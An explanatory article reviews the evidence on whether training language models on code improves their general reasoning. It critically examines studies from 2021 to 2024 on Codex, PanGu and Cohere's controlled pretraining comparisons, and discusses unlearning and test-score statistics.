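# How entangled coding ability is with general reasoning in language models

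## What it means for coding and reasoning to be entangled

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. That collection nearly always includes code, mainly because people want models that can write software. Many researchers have come to believe that training on a lot of code also makes a model better at mathematics, planning and logic.

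Entanglement is the degree to which removing one ability, or the data behind it, damages another. If coding and reasoning are strongly entangled, a developer who wants a capable model that cannot program, perhaps out of fear of automated hacking, will have to accept weaker reasoning. Otherwise, leaving code out of the training data may damage little besides coding ability. However, researchers use the word "entanglement" for at least three different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

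### How a language model is made

A model reads and writes tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The Apertus models, which Swiss public institutions build in the open, start from a list of 131,072 text tokens (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). Training data is also measured in tokens, so the code share of a training set is the fraction of its tokens that are program code. That share depends slightly on the token list. For example, adding tokens for runs of blank space let OpenAI's early coding model Codex represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*).

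At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, p = 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, p = 0.5 a loss of 0.7 and p = 0.01 a loss of 4.6. Training gradually adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. The calculation is the same for a line of Python and a line of a novel, so any separation between coding and other abilities in the finished model has to arise during training.

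Pretraining, the longest stage, applies this procedure to a broad mixture. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training process for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens are 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.89% code from the hosting site GitHub; the rest are mathematical pages, research papers and encyclopedias. The model is trained on more code than the 6.89%, because the web pages include code-adjacent text (tutorials, notebooks and question-and-answer pages that mix code with prose). Even a model trained without code files may have been trained on some code. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) describes models trained at Google on data that did not deliberately include source files, yet 18.7 billion of the 2.81 trillion tokens came from web pages that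 contained code. Some experimenters therefore isolate pure code, meaning standalone executable programs without explanations or comments.

Towards the end of training, many developers switch to a smaller and better data mixture while they shrink the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, towards zero. This phase is called the cooldown. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the best results when the cooldown occupied only the last tenth of training and included the data that mattered most. Developers also use the term midtraining for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically one shorter than pretraining, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Olmo 3's midtraining phase has 100 billion tokens, and about 20% of them are code, roughly three times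 the share in pretraining.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer requests. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from checking a mathematics answer against the known one or from running the code the model wrote. Code can enter at every stage, and the later stages, called post-training, change scores substantially. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scores 43.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while Olmo 3.1 Think, a post-trained model of the same size, scores 96.2%. We can therefore learn little about the effects of pretraining data by comparing two finished models unless everything after pretraining was the same.

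### Transfer, shared parts and relearning

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Coding and reasoning are entangled in this sense if code in the training data raises scores on problems that contain no code. *Position* (2026), a paper on the term "machine unlearning", discusses the standard reference point for removing data from a model, which is the model that retraining without that data would have produced. If the data contributed to another ability, as code does to reasoning when the two are entangled, faithful removal must lose that ability as well. A method that preserves the ability may be useful, but under this definition it counts as suppression or editing rather than unlearning.

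Coding and reasoning can be entangled in the sense that they use the same parts of the network. A model's layers contain many thousands of small units called neurons, and some of the neurons it uses for code may also be used for arithmetic. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each neuron contributed to 46 tasks in six open models and kept the top 0.1% for each task. They grouped arithmetic, logic and code together as formal reasoning, alongside groups for language, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks from the same group shared 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different groups. They also ran ablations, which test what an ingredient contributes by running or training a model without it. Disrupting the neurons behind one formal task lowered accuracy by an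 average of 32 points on other formal tasks and 3 points on tasks from other groups.

That is decent evidence that code and arithmetic lie close together in these models, with two reservations. The 12.9% averages over all four groups, so it doesn't measure the overlap between code and arithmetic specifically. The code tasks also mostly involve predicting what a short program prints, which requires reading code rather than writing it. Tracing a program that computes 4 × 4 + 3 requires arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found a compact set of neurons used for sums in symbols, code and word problems, while lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format. The overlap between formats there may come from the sums themselves.

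Sharing matters most when removing an ability from a trained model, which is the aim of unlearning. Unlearning methods use a forget set, the data on which the model should get worse, and a retain set, on which its performance should stay the same. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) proposed an "entanglement score" for how closely a model's internal representations of the two sets intermingle, and found unlearning harder when the score was higher. That experiment varied which examples to forget, whereas Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data fixed and varied the model. They trained six small models on English Wikipedia, separating biology from the rest to different degrees, then tried to remove the biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models suffered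 about a quarter of the collateral damage with two methods, but the advantage was only 1.3-fold with a third method. The study tested factual knowledge, so its results may not apply to a skill like programming.

Relearning is the recovery of a missing ability through further training. A model might reason well, fail every programming test, and still need only a little training on code to become a competent programmer. This could happen for two reasons. The model may have kept its coding ability, because the removal only blocked its expression; *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) treats it as established that abilities are hard to remove from a base model. Or the model may never have learned to code, and picks it up fast because it can already read instructions, follow rules and do arithmetic. Data filtering removes chosen material before training starts, so a filtered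 model has no blocked ability to recover, and its relearning is a cleaner measure of the second reason.

Transfer, shared parts and relearning can each occur without the other two. If code files help with mathematics only because their comments contain careful explanations in English, there is transfer, but the neurons that produce Python could be separate from those that do mathematics, and disabling them would not harm the mathematics. If ordinary text already gives the arithmetic neurons all the practice they need, tracing a program will still use them, so the parts are shared, but more code in the training data will not help with word problems. The overlap that Han and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the finding by Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, that pure code did not generally improve reasoning. Relearning occurs alone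 if a removal method switches off a self-contained coding circuit and a few steps of training switch it back on, with mathematics unaffected throughout.

### Replacing text with code, or adding code to it

To measure transfer, one trains models that differ in their code and compares them. But if half of the training tokens become code, what happens to the text that was there before? Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, set out the two possible answers and tried both. In a fixed-budget comparison (they call it "competitive") the total number of tokens stays constant, so code displaces text. In an additive comparison the amount of text stays constant and the code comes on top. With m for the code share, the additive total is

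N_total = N_lang / (1 − m),

where N_lang is the number of text tokens. Petty and colleagues began from 132 billion tokens of text. At a code share of 50% the additive total is 132 / 0.5 = 264 billion tokens, half of them code. The fixed-budget model with the same 50% share sees 132 billion tokens altogether, and only 66 billion of those are text.

| Code share | Fixed budget: text + code (billions) | Additive: text + code (billions) |
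|---|---|---|
| 0% | 132 + 0 = 132 | 132 + 0 = 132 |
| 25% | 99 + 33 = 132 | 132 + 44 = 176 |
| 50% | 66 + 66 = 132 | 132 + 132 = 264 |

The fixed-budget design tests whether, for a set number of training tokens, the next token is better used on code or on text. The additive design tests whether code contributes anything to a model already trained on the full amount of text. When a fixed-budget model gets worse at, say, general knowledge, the cause may be the missing 66 billion tokens of text and not the code. An improvement is strong evidence for code because it occurs despite that loss. In the additive design, a decline is more informative because no text has been removed, whereas an improvement may come merely from training for twice as long. Petty and colleagues addressed this by training text-only models on the same total number of tokens. Comparing 264 billion tokens of half code and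 half text with 264 billion tokens of pure text is again a fixed-budget comparison, at a larger budget.

The additive and fixed-budget designs are nearly the same at the code shares developers use in pretraining. At Olmo 3's code share of 6.89%, the fixed-budget model would keep 123 of its 132 billion text tokens. The distinction matters when developers remove code from the training data. Deleting the code and training on what is left reverses the additive comparison, while replacing the code with more text reverses the fixed-budget one.

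### What the tests contain

The standard measures of coding in this literature are two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand because public code already contained solutions to existing exercises. Each problem gives the name of a function and a description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The model writes the function and succeeds if it passes every test, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. MBPP, from Austin and colleagues, has 974 tasks for entry-level programmers, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, with three tests each. Austin and colleagues examined 100 of these tasks closely and found that 58 were mathematical. A model that loses mathematical ability will therefore also lose part of its coding score, so a simultaneous fall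 in both does not establish that the two abilities are entangled.

The usual mathematics tests are GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. Commonsense tests are mostly multiple choice and require everyday knowledge, such as whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack. Planning tests give the model a starting position, a goal and a set of permitted moves, often involving blocks on a table, and a program checks whether the model's proposed moves are legal and reach the goal.

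The best current models can do most of this easily. But researchers who train dozens of models from scratch can afford only small ones (those of Petty and colleagues have 374 million parameters), and the same tests may be too hard for them. Ettinger and colleagues warn that small models can score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. If two models both score 25% on four-way multiple-choice questions, which is chance, the difference in their training data may have had no effect, or the test may have been too hard to show one.

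### Reading the scores

Coding scores usually take the form pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes a problem's tests. Models choose tokens partly at random, so repeated attempts differ. Chen and colleagues draw n programs for a problem, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k programs that contain no success. Take n = 5 programs of which c = 1 passes. Then pass@1 is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Five programs form ten pairs, six of which leave out the good program, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The tempting shortcut of treating each attempt as an independent 20% chance gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

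Whether a model counts as able to program depends a good deal on k, the number of attempts it gets at each problem. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 77.5% with a hundred. A model with a pass@1 near zero may still have the ability, and someone with a test suite could use it by generating many attempts and keeping those that pass.

Low scores also make relative changes look large. If a model solves 3 of the 164 HumanEval problems and then 5 after a change to its data, its score has improved by 67% in relative terms but only 1.2 percentage points in absolute terms, from 1.8% to 3.0%. That gain is well within the noise. The standard error of a score p on N problems is about √(p(1 − p)/N), which makes the gain about 0.7 standard errors of the difference between the two scores. Changes in higher scores can also be within the noise. *Contrastive Representation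 Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a HumanEval decline from 45.1% to 41.5%, or six problems, and puts it at 0.67 standard errors.

One way around this problem is to measure loss, which changes smoothly long before a model gets any answers right. Ettinger and colleagues compare their small models by the probability they give to correct answers. Some researchers working on keeping abilities out of pretraining convert loss into a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training compute that a baseline model had used when it reached the same loss as the model being tested.

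## 2021–2023: how code came to be credited with reasoning

The belief that code teaches reasoning began as an inference about models whose training data OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia. Codex followed in July 2021, a 12-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family with further training on code. In 2022 OpenAI offered a second generation of models that were far better than GPT-3 at working through word problems step by step. Training on code was one of the few differences outsiders knew of between the two generations.

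### A suspect found by elimination

Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) made the case in an essay released on 11 December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. They wanted to trace each of ChatGPT's abilities to the training step that produced it, so that open projects could reproduce the model. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, was the ability that mattered most for the later debate.

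Text-davinci-001 had received instruction tuning but was poor at chain-of-thought reasoning. Code-davinci-002, a newer Codex model, was good at it, and so was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had made by instruction-tuning code-davinci-002. Fu and colleagues saw instruction tuning and training on code as the two main differences between these 002 models and the original GPT-3. Since instruction tuning had not made text-davinci-001 good at chain-of-thought reasoning, they called code the "number one suspect" for the source of the ability.

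Other evidence supported the idea that models learned to reason from code. Google's PaLM, with about 5% code in its training data, could also reason in steps. The first Codex had learned from 159 gigabytes of code, equal to 28% of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training data. That seemed enough to teach a model something new, whereas OpenAI's 77,000 instruction examples seemed too few to do more than bring out abilities the model already had. HELM, a large Stanford evaluation, had also found strong reasoning in models trained on code. The idea was intuitive too. A program solves a problem in ordered steps, and a line of code often depends on a definition far above it, but the next word of prose mostly depends on the words just before it.

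The essay itself gives reasons to think that its argument by elimination considered too few explanations. Code-davinci-002 could take in 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 2,048 for GPT-3, and its training data ran to 2021 rather than 2019. Fu and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably started from a different base model, possibly a much larger one. Code was therefore added along with newer data, a longer input and perhaps a bigger network. Fu and colleagues also could not be sure that the 001 text models had been trained without code. They first wrote that text-davinci-001 could not do chain-of-thought reasoning at all, then corrected this after the Google researcher Denny Zhou pointed out that it could, only much worse. The correction makes the difference between the models easier to attribute to size or better data.

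Outsiders could test the finished models, but testing could not show which of OpenAI's changes had produced the improvement. Fu and colleagues described their observations as correlations, said there was "no hard evidence" that code was the cause, and called it a hypothesis they tended to believe. They suggested comparing the 12-billion-parameter Codex with Google's T5 and Flan-T5, which were about the same size, and noted that nobody had done this yet.

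Later authors repeated the comparison less carefully. *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?* (2023) reported that Codex beat GPT-3 at arithmetic reasoning with the same number of parameters. But OpenAI had not published the size of the newer Codex, and the essay that popularised the comparison had suggested it might be larger than GPT-3.

### Early tests outside programming

Two months before that essay, Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, tested code-davinci-002 on three tasks that involve no programming. In the first, the model plans an everyday activity as a graph whose arrows show which steps must come before others, such as cooling pies before serving them. In the second, it tracks water, light and carbon dioxide through a description of photosynthesis. In the third, it generates a graph of how an argument supports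 or counters a belief.

They asked for the answers in Python. They wrote each plan as a class, with each step as an object and each arrow as an attribute of that object. The prompt contained 3 to 30 solved examples, and Codex completed the next one. On following substances through a process, Codex scored 63.0 and text-davinci-002, prompted in ordinary text, scored 58.0. (The measure, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it found.) On whole plans, Codex came closer to the wording of the reference plans, but text-davinci-002 got the shape of the graph exactly right more often, 64% against 53%.

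Codex might have done better because it reasons better or because it writes Python better. To separate these explanations, Madaan and colleagues gave each model both kinds of prompt.

| Model and prompt | Links between steps of a plan (F1) | Well-formed argument graphs (%) | Argument graphs with the right stance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, text | 43.1 | 33.2 | 7.1 |
| text-davinci-002, Python | 49.3 | 33.0 | 15.4 |
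| Codex, text | 44.5 | 38.0 | 18.2 |
| Codex, Python | 56.5 | 45.2 | 23.7 |

For the links in a plan, Codex led by only 1.4 points when both models wrote text and by 7.2 when both wrote Python. Most of its advantage there seems to come from fluency in the Python format. The last column is better evidence for reasoning, because Codex led by 11 points without any Python. But the baseline is not very steady, because the paper's main results list text-davinci-002 at 23.6%, not 33.2%, for well-formed graphs from a text prompt.

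The more serious problem is the choice of baseline. Madaan and colleagues treated text-davinci-002 as a model of natural language, "popularly known as GPT-3". If Fu and colleagues are right about its origins, it was derived from the same Codex model it was compared with, so both models had trained on code. Instruction tuning could explain the gap instead. Fu and colleagues thought it very likely that this tuning had weakened text-davinci-002's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, and all three tasks relied on that ability.

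Researchers made a similar argument about entity tracking, the ability to follow how things change over the course of a text. If a recipe says to mix eggs, sugar and flour into a batter and then check the batter for lumps of flour, the reader has to know that the flour is now in the batter. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities* (2024) recounts that Kim and Schuster had found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could do this to a fair degree and that GPT-3 apparently could not. They too suspected that training on code explained the difference, but could not check because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. The hypothesis is plausible, since anyone reading a program has to track the value of each variable from line to line. In the 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues compared existing models with and without code training and concluded that code does improve entity tracking.

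Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) also compared existing models, using behavioural tasks from cognitive psychology, and found no benefit from code. Both results can be right, because entity tracking closely resembles something programs require, while many tasks in a broad psychological set may not.

Neither study could fully isolate the effect of code, as Petty and colleagues pointed out. The best available pairs of open models, such as Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama or Google's Gemma and CodeGemma, consist of a general model and a copy of it with further training on code. The copy has seen more data, so an improvement might come from the extra training. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the extra code may have helped with some skills while the model lost some of what it had learned from text. The pairs differ only in whether they had the extra code, so comparing them can't show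 how much code is best.

### The PanGu experiment

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, went further by training their own model. By then the hypothesis was more firmly held. Their introduction says Fu and colleagues "verified" that models trained on code reason well, and calls code data essential for reasoning. Their related work section more cautiously concedes that differences between models in size, data and undisclosed training details make the effect of code hard to determine.

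The baselines were two existing Chinese-language PanGu models, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, both trained on text. Ma and colleagues collected 100 gigabytes of text from similar sources, added about 50 gigabytes of Python, and trained a new 2.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on the mixture. They intended the comparison to show the effect of adding code to the text data.

They used six tests. Four had no connection with code: logic questions from a Chinese exam collection, questions from China's national judicial examination, science questions, and analogies from the civil service examination. In the fifth, the model had to judge whether a piece of code answers a question, and in the sixth it had to write short programs for problems from MBPP. For the multiple-choice tests, the experimenters inserted each possible answer into a sentence and took the version to which the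 model gave the highest probability, so the model did not write anything. For MBPP, they measured how far the wording of the program overlapped with a reference solution, on a scale to 100, which does not show whether the program worked.

| Test | Text, 2.6B | Text, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Law | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
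| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Judging code | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code (overlap) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

Ma and colleagues concluded that code in pretraining "significantly" improves general reasoning. The model with code beat the text model of the same size on every test, but the margins were tiny. The logic scores are multiples of 1/22, so the two small models answered 8 and 9 of 22 questions correctly. The science scores differ by 0.13 points. The percentages for law and analogies fit tests of 1,000 and 335 questions, which would make each gain about one standard error. The code-judging test asks whether code is correct or wrong, so 50.5% is about what random guessing would score. All five multiple-choice results favour code, which is some evidence of a benefit because it would happen only one time in 32 if each result were a coin flip. But each model was trained only once,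 and a lucky run could raise several scores together.

They also reported that the small model with code was more effective than the text model five times its size. That is not true for logic, where the larger model answered 10 questions correctly. The larger model was also a weak baseline because, by Petty and colleagues' figures, it had trained on about 26.5 billion tokens, or two per parameter, too few for a network that large to show much of its advantage.

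### Code at the later stages

Ma and colleagues then instruction-tuned the models, either with or without about 150,000 code-related examples. Each table heading lists the pretraining data first and the tuning data second.

| Test | Text, then text (2.6B) | Text, then text and code (2.6B) | Text, then text (13B) | Text, then text and code (13B) | Text and code at both stages (2.6B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
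| Logic | 36.4 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| Law | 25.2 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 27.1 |
| Science | 44.5 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| Analogies | 30.5 | 28.7 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Judging code | 45.2 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 52.0 | 52.5 |
| Writing code (overlap) | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 24.9 |

Code in the tuning data clearly improved coding, but its effects on other tasks were inconsistent. It lowered the small model's scores on science and analogies and raised the large model's on both. Ma and colleagues took this to mean that code belongs in pretraining if the aim is general reasoning, but their table gives little support for that either. Of the two small models tuned with code, the one that had also seen code in pretraining was a point better at law, equal at logic, and about 1.5 points worse at both science and analogies. Any general advantage it had before tuning was gone, though its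 lead in writing code had grown, from 5.1 against 0.5 before tuning to 24.9 against 5.6 after.

Another experiment relevant to the claim about chain-of-thought reasoning added a worked explanation to the prompt. On science, this raised the text model's score from 45.9% to 68.8% and the code model's from 46.1% to 70.3%. On analogies, the text model reached 69.6% and the code model 72.8%. The code model scored higher on both tasks, but its lead on analogies shrank slightly, from 3.9 points to 3.3. Because the models were given the explanations, the experiment does not test whether a model learns from code to produce a chain of reasoning itself.

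Ma and colleagues also varied the order of the tuning data for the model pretrained on code. A mixture that started at half code and fell to 30% gave the best results on code and logic. On logic, the model answered 9 questions correctly, compared with 7 when the mixture was constant. The constant mixture gave slightly better results on law, science and analogies. These results only weakly support the paper's claim that changing the mixture helps a model learn reasoning step by step.

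Outside coding, the clearest effect was a drop in scores on a reading test that asks the model to copy the answer from a passage. Adding code in pretraining cut the F1 score from 15.3 to 8.7, and adding it during tuning cut the score from 34.9 to 25.1. Ma and colleagues suggested that the model had not learned text and code thoroughly and confused them. The comparison was meant to add code without removing text, so the decline in pretraining is some evidence that the code itself hurt performance on this test.

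### More code or more training?

Petty and colleagues objected that Ma and colleagues had not held enough constant. The PanGu baseline had trained on about 26.5 billion tokens and the model with code on about 42 billion, nearly 60% more. The models also had different numbers of attention heads (the components that relate one token to another) and slightly different optimiser settings, whose effects the extra training steps would magnify. Ma and colleagues' paper does not make clear whether the final mixture kept all 100 gigabytes of text.

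The token counts are hard to compare because the baseline had a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens and the new model had one of 130,044, so the same page would be a different number of tokens in each. The comparison also lacked a control model with the new model's design and vocabulary, trained on 42 billion tokens of text alone. Without that control, the small gains might come from code, longer training or the other changes.

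Longpre and colleagues (2024) removed code from a training corpus and, by Petty and colleagues' account, the model became worse at answering questions in several domains. This is the experiment closest to what a developer would do to keep coding ability out of a model. However, the decline may not be due to the absence of code itself, because Longpre and colleagues did not replace the code with other data, and training on less data usually makes a model worse at most things. A smaller corpus also disturbs settings that depend on the length of training, such as the learning rate schedule.

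Removing code from a training corpus also makes the corpus smaller, so a model trained on it could do worse simply because it saw less data. One way to control for this is to remove the same number of tokens of ordinary text from a second copy of the corpus and see which model performs worse. Another is to replace the removed code with new text. The second test would be more useful to a developer, who could make up for any loss due to quantity alone by adding more text.

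### Code in the training mixtures

Developers increased the share of code in their training data before better experiments had been done. As far as Fu and colleagues could tell, GPT-3 was not deliberately trained on code, while about 5% of PaLM's training data was code. Code from GitHub made up 4.5% of the training data for Meta's original LLaMA in February 2023. For Llama 3 in 2024, the share of code was 17%.

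It is hard to tell how much of that growth came from the belief about reasoning, because developers also wanted programming assistants, which need code in their training data whether or not it helps with logic or law. The growth was also uneven, and Olmo 3's pretraining share in 2025 was well below Llama 3's. Adding code carried little risk for anyone who wanted a model that could program, since the model would write better software even if the hypothesis about reasoning was wrong. A developer who wants to leave code out needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, because if it is, leaving code out would weaken the model's reasoning.

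## 2024: the first controlled comparisons of models with and without code

In 2024 two groups trained models from scratch, varying the amount of code and keeping most other things the same. For *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) pretrained 64 models at Cohere, keeping total tokens equal within each comparison. Petty and colleagues used smaller models but trained each mixture with five random seeds. They tested both replacing text with code within a fixed total and adding code to a fixed amount of text. Both groups found that a moderate amount of code helps with some non-programming tasks, but that factual knowledge declines as the share of code rises.

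### From no code to all code

Aryabumi and colleagues built their plain-text corpus from SlimPajama, a cleaned public collection of web pages, books, research papers and encyclopedia articles. They removed everything that came from GitHub or from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that programmers use heavily. This left 503 billion of the original 627 billion tokens. Some code on ordinary web pages presumably remained, but the models trained on this text can't have learned much from it, because they could hardly write a working program. The code came from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed GitHub files. After filtering, it supplied 139 billion tokens in the 25 most common programming languages.

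In the simplest experiment, six models with 470 million parameters were each trained on 200 billion tokens, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% were code. The reasoning score is the average over eleven sets of questions in ordinary English, on topics such as everyday physics, social situations, story endings, what a pronoun refers to and easy science. The knowledge score is the average over two sets of factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. The coding score is the average pass@1 on HumanEval and MBPP.

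| Code share | Reasoning, relative to no code | World knowledge, relative to no code | Coding, as a share of the all-code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | baseline | baseline | 0% |
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% | 38% |
| 75% | no clear loss | −31% | in between |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% | 100% |

Coding improves almost linearly with the share of code. Knowledge falls slowly at first and then steeply, since code files don't contain the answers to questions about history or geography. Reasoning rises slightly, stays level over a wide range and drops sharply once the text is nearly gone. At a code share of 75%, the model had seen 50 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what the text-only model saw, and its reasoning was no worse. Perhaps it learned from code some of what it would have learned from the missing text, or a model this small may get most of what it can use for reasoning questions from the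 first 50 billion tokens of text.

For a developer thinking of leaving code out, the important figure is the 3.4% gain in reasoning at a code share of 25%. Reasoning scores in these experiments are around 50, so the gain is a little under two points, and it was measured with only one model at each share. The experiments also included no model between 0% and 25% code, the range where most developers' pretraining mixtures lie. Reasoning might get its full benefit from 5% code or keep improving up to 25%.

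### Starting with code and switching to text

The paper's abstract gives larger figures, with gains of up to 8.2% in reasoning and 4.2% in world knowledge, and a twelvefold gain in coding. These come from a different experiment, which tested the order of the training data. One model was trained on 400 billion tokens of text, and another on 400 billion tokens that were half text and half code. Two more were trained in two stages, one starting with 200 billion tokens of code and the other with 200 billion of the even mixture, followed in both cases by 200 billion tokens of mostly text.

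| Model | First stage: text + code (billions) | Second stage: text + code (billions) | Reasoning | Knowledge | Coding | Reasoning after cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 + 0 | none | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 54.1 |
| Balanced | 200 + 200 | none | 51.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 53.2 |
| Balanced, then text | 100 + 100 | 180 + 20 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 54.9 |
| Code, then text | 0 + 200 | 180 + 20 | 53.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 52.1 |

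The 8.2% is the relative gain from 49.0 to 53.0, and the model that began with only code gained 8.8%. Aryabumi and colleagues kept 10% code in the second stage of both models to avoid an abrupt change of data and to preserve the benefits of code, so their experiment can't separate the effect of starting with code from that of continuing to train on some. The other headline figures are relative gains on low scores. World knowledge rose by 0.4 points, and coding rose twelvefold, from 0.4% to 4.8%.

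Even so, the model that began with code beat the text-only model by 4.3 points on reasoning, though it had trained on less than half as much text (180 billion tokens). If the scores are right, this is stronger evidence of transfer than the 3.4% in the first experiment.

But the text-only score of 49.0 looks too low. A model trained on the even mixture for only 200 billion tokens scored 52.0. In the first experiment, no mixture beat the text-only model by more than 3.4% at that length of training, so if the even mixture was the same in both experiments, a text-only model should have scored at least 50.3 after 200 billion tokens. It would be odd for another 200 billion tokens of text to make the model worse. The balanced model's advantage over text-only is also 3.2% in the paper's prose but 5.7% by the scores in its table. A text-only score of 50.2 would give 3.2%, and it would reduce the headline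 gain from 8.2% to 5.6%.

The comparison also lacked a control for training in stages. Each stage probably raised and lowered the learning rate afresh, so the two-stage models would have gone through that cycle twice and the text-only model once. Training a model on text and then restarting it on more text would have shown whether the restart itself helps.

Aryabumi and colleagues repeated the three recipes that include code using models with 2.8 billion parameters. A single run at that size took 13,824 chip-hours, compared with 4,736 for the small models. On natural-language tasks, the model that began with code beat the balanced one by 6.9%, and the model that went from the balanced mixture to text beat it by 6.1%. Both were more than 40% worse than the balanced model at coding. The order of the data seems to matter at the larger size too. But all three models were trained on well over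 100 billion tokens of code, so this comparison doesn't show whether a larger model reasons worse without code.

Another language model judged open-ended writing by choosing between pairs of answers to 200 prompts unrelated to code. It chose the answer from the model that began with code 53.3% of the time and the text-only model's answer 46.7% of the time. The abstract reports the gap between these shares as a 6.6% improvement. With 200 prompts, the standard error of each share is about 3.5 points, so the result is compatible with no difference.

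### Code at the end of training, and better code

The cooldown experiments took the model trained first on the balanced mixture and then on text, and trained it on another 40 billion tokens of high-quality data, including mathematics and example instructions. When 20% of this data was code, reasoning improved by 3.6%, world knowledge by 10.1% and coding by 20%. A cooldown with the same number of tokens but no code improved world knowledge by 3.1% and did not improve reasoning or coding.

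The last column of the table above makes the case for code earlier in training look weaker. After a cooldown that included code, the text-only model scored 54.1 for reasoning, only 0.8 points below the best model and ahead of the other two. The model that had started with code fell from best at reasoning to worst. The text-only model was trained on 8 billion tokens of code, less than 2% of its training data. A little code at the end may do nearly as much for reasoning as much more code earlier. Alternatively, the mathematics and instructions in the cooldown may have made up for the missing code, or the earlier score of 49.0 may have been a fluke. The table doesn't include a text-only model with a code-free cooldown, which is what a developer would train to keep code out altogether.

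Another set of runs tested which kind of code is best. The baseline model was trained only on web code (200 billion tokens), and each variant replaced part of that code with other material.

| Replacement for part of the web code | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% markup (Markdown, HTML and similar formats) | +2.8% | −15.7% |
| 15% code-adjacent text | +6.3% | −9.4% |
| 10% synthetic code | +9.0% | +44.9% |

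The synthetic code was a private set of formally verified, machine-written Python problems. It contained only 3.2 billion tokens, so the model must have trained on it about six times. The gain in coding is impressive for a tenth of the data. The gain in reasoning is less impressive because the baseline model had been trained on hardly any English outside comments, and almost anything containing explanations would probably help it. More than half of the markup files are Markdown, which people mainly use for documents, and the code-adjacent text includes Stack Exchange discussions. When Aryabumi and colleagues added synthetic code to the recipe that moves from the balanced mixture to text, coding still improved by 35%, but reasoning improved by only 2%.

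The results depend on a broad definition of code that includes markup, which made up 20% of the first-stage training data for the model that began with code. That definition was disputed in 2026, when training on pure code lowered mathematics scores in a much larger test.

### Arithmetic and formal language

The claim that code teaches reasoning began with models that could work through word problems, but none of the tests in the main comparisons is mathematical. An appendix to the conference version of the paper, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), has one chart of scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, for the 470-million-parameter models after cooldown. Every model trained on code at some stage scored higher than the model trained without it. The best model, trained on code at every stage, answered 4.12% of the problems correctly, which the paper describes as a rise from 2.9%.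 That relative gain of 42% amounts to about 16 more correct answers out of 1,319, or 1.7 standard errors of the difference.

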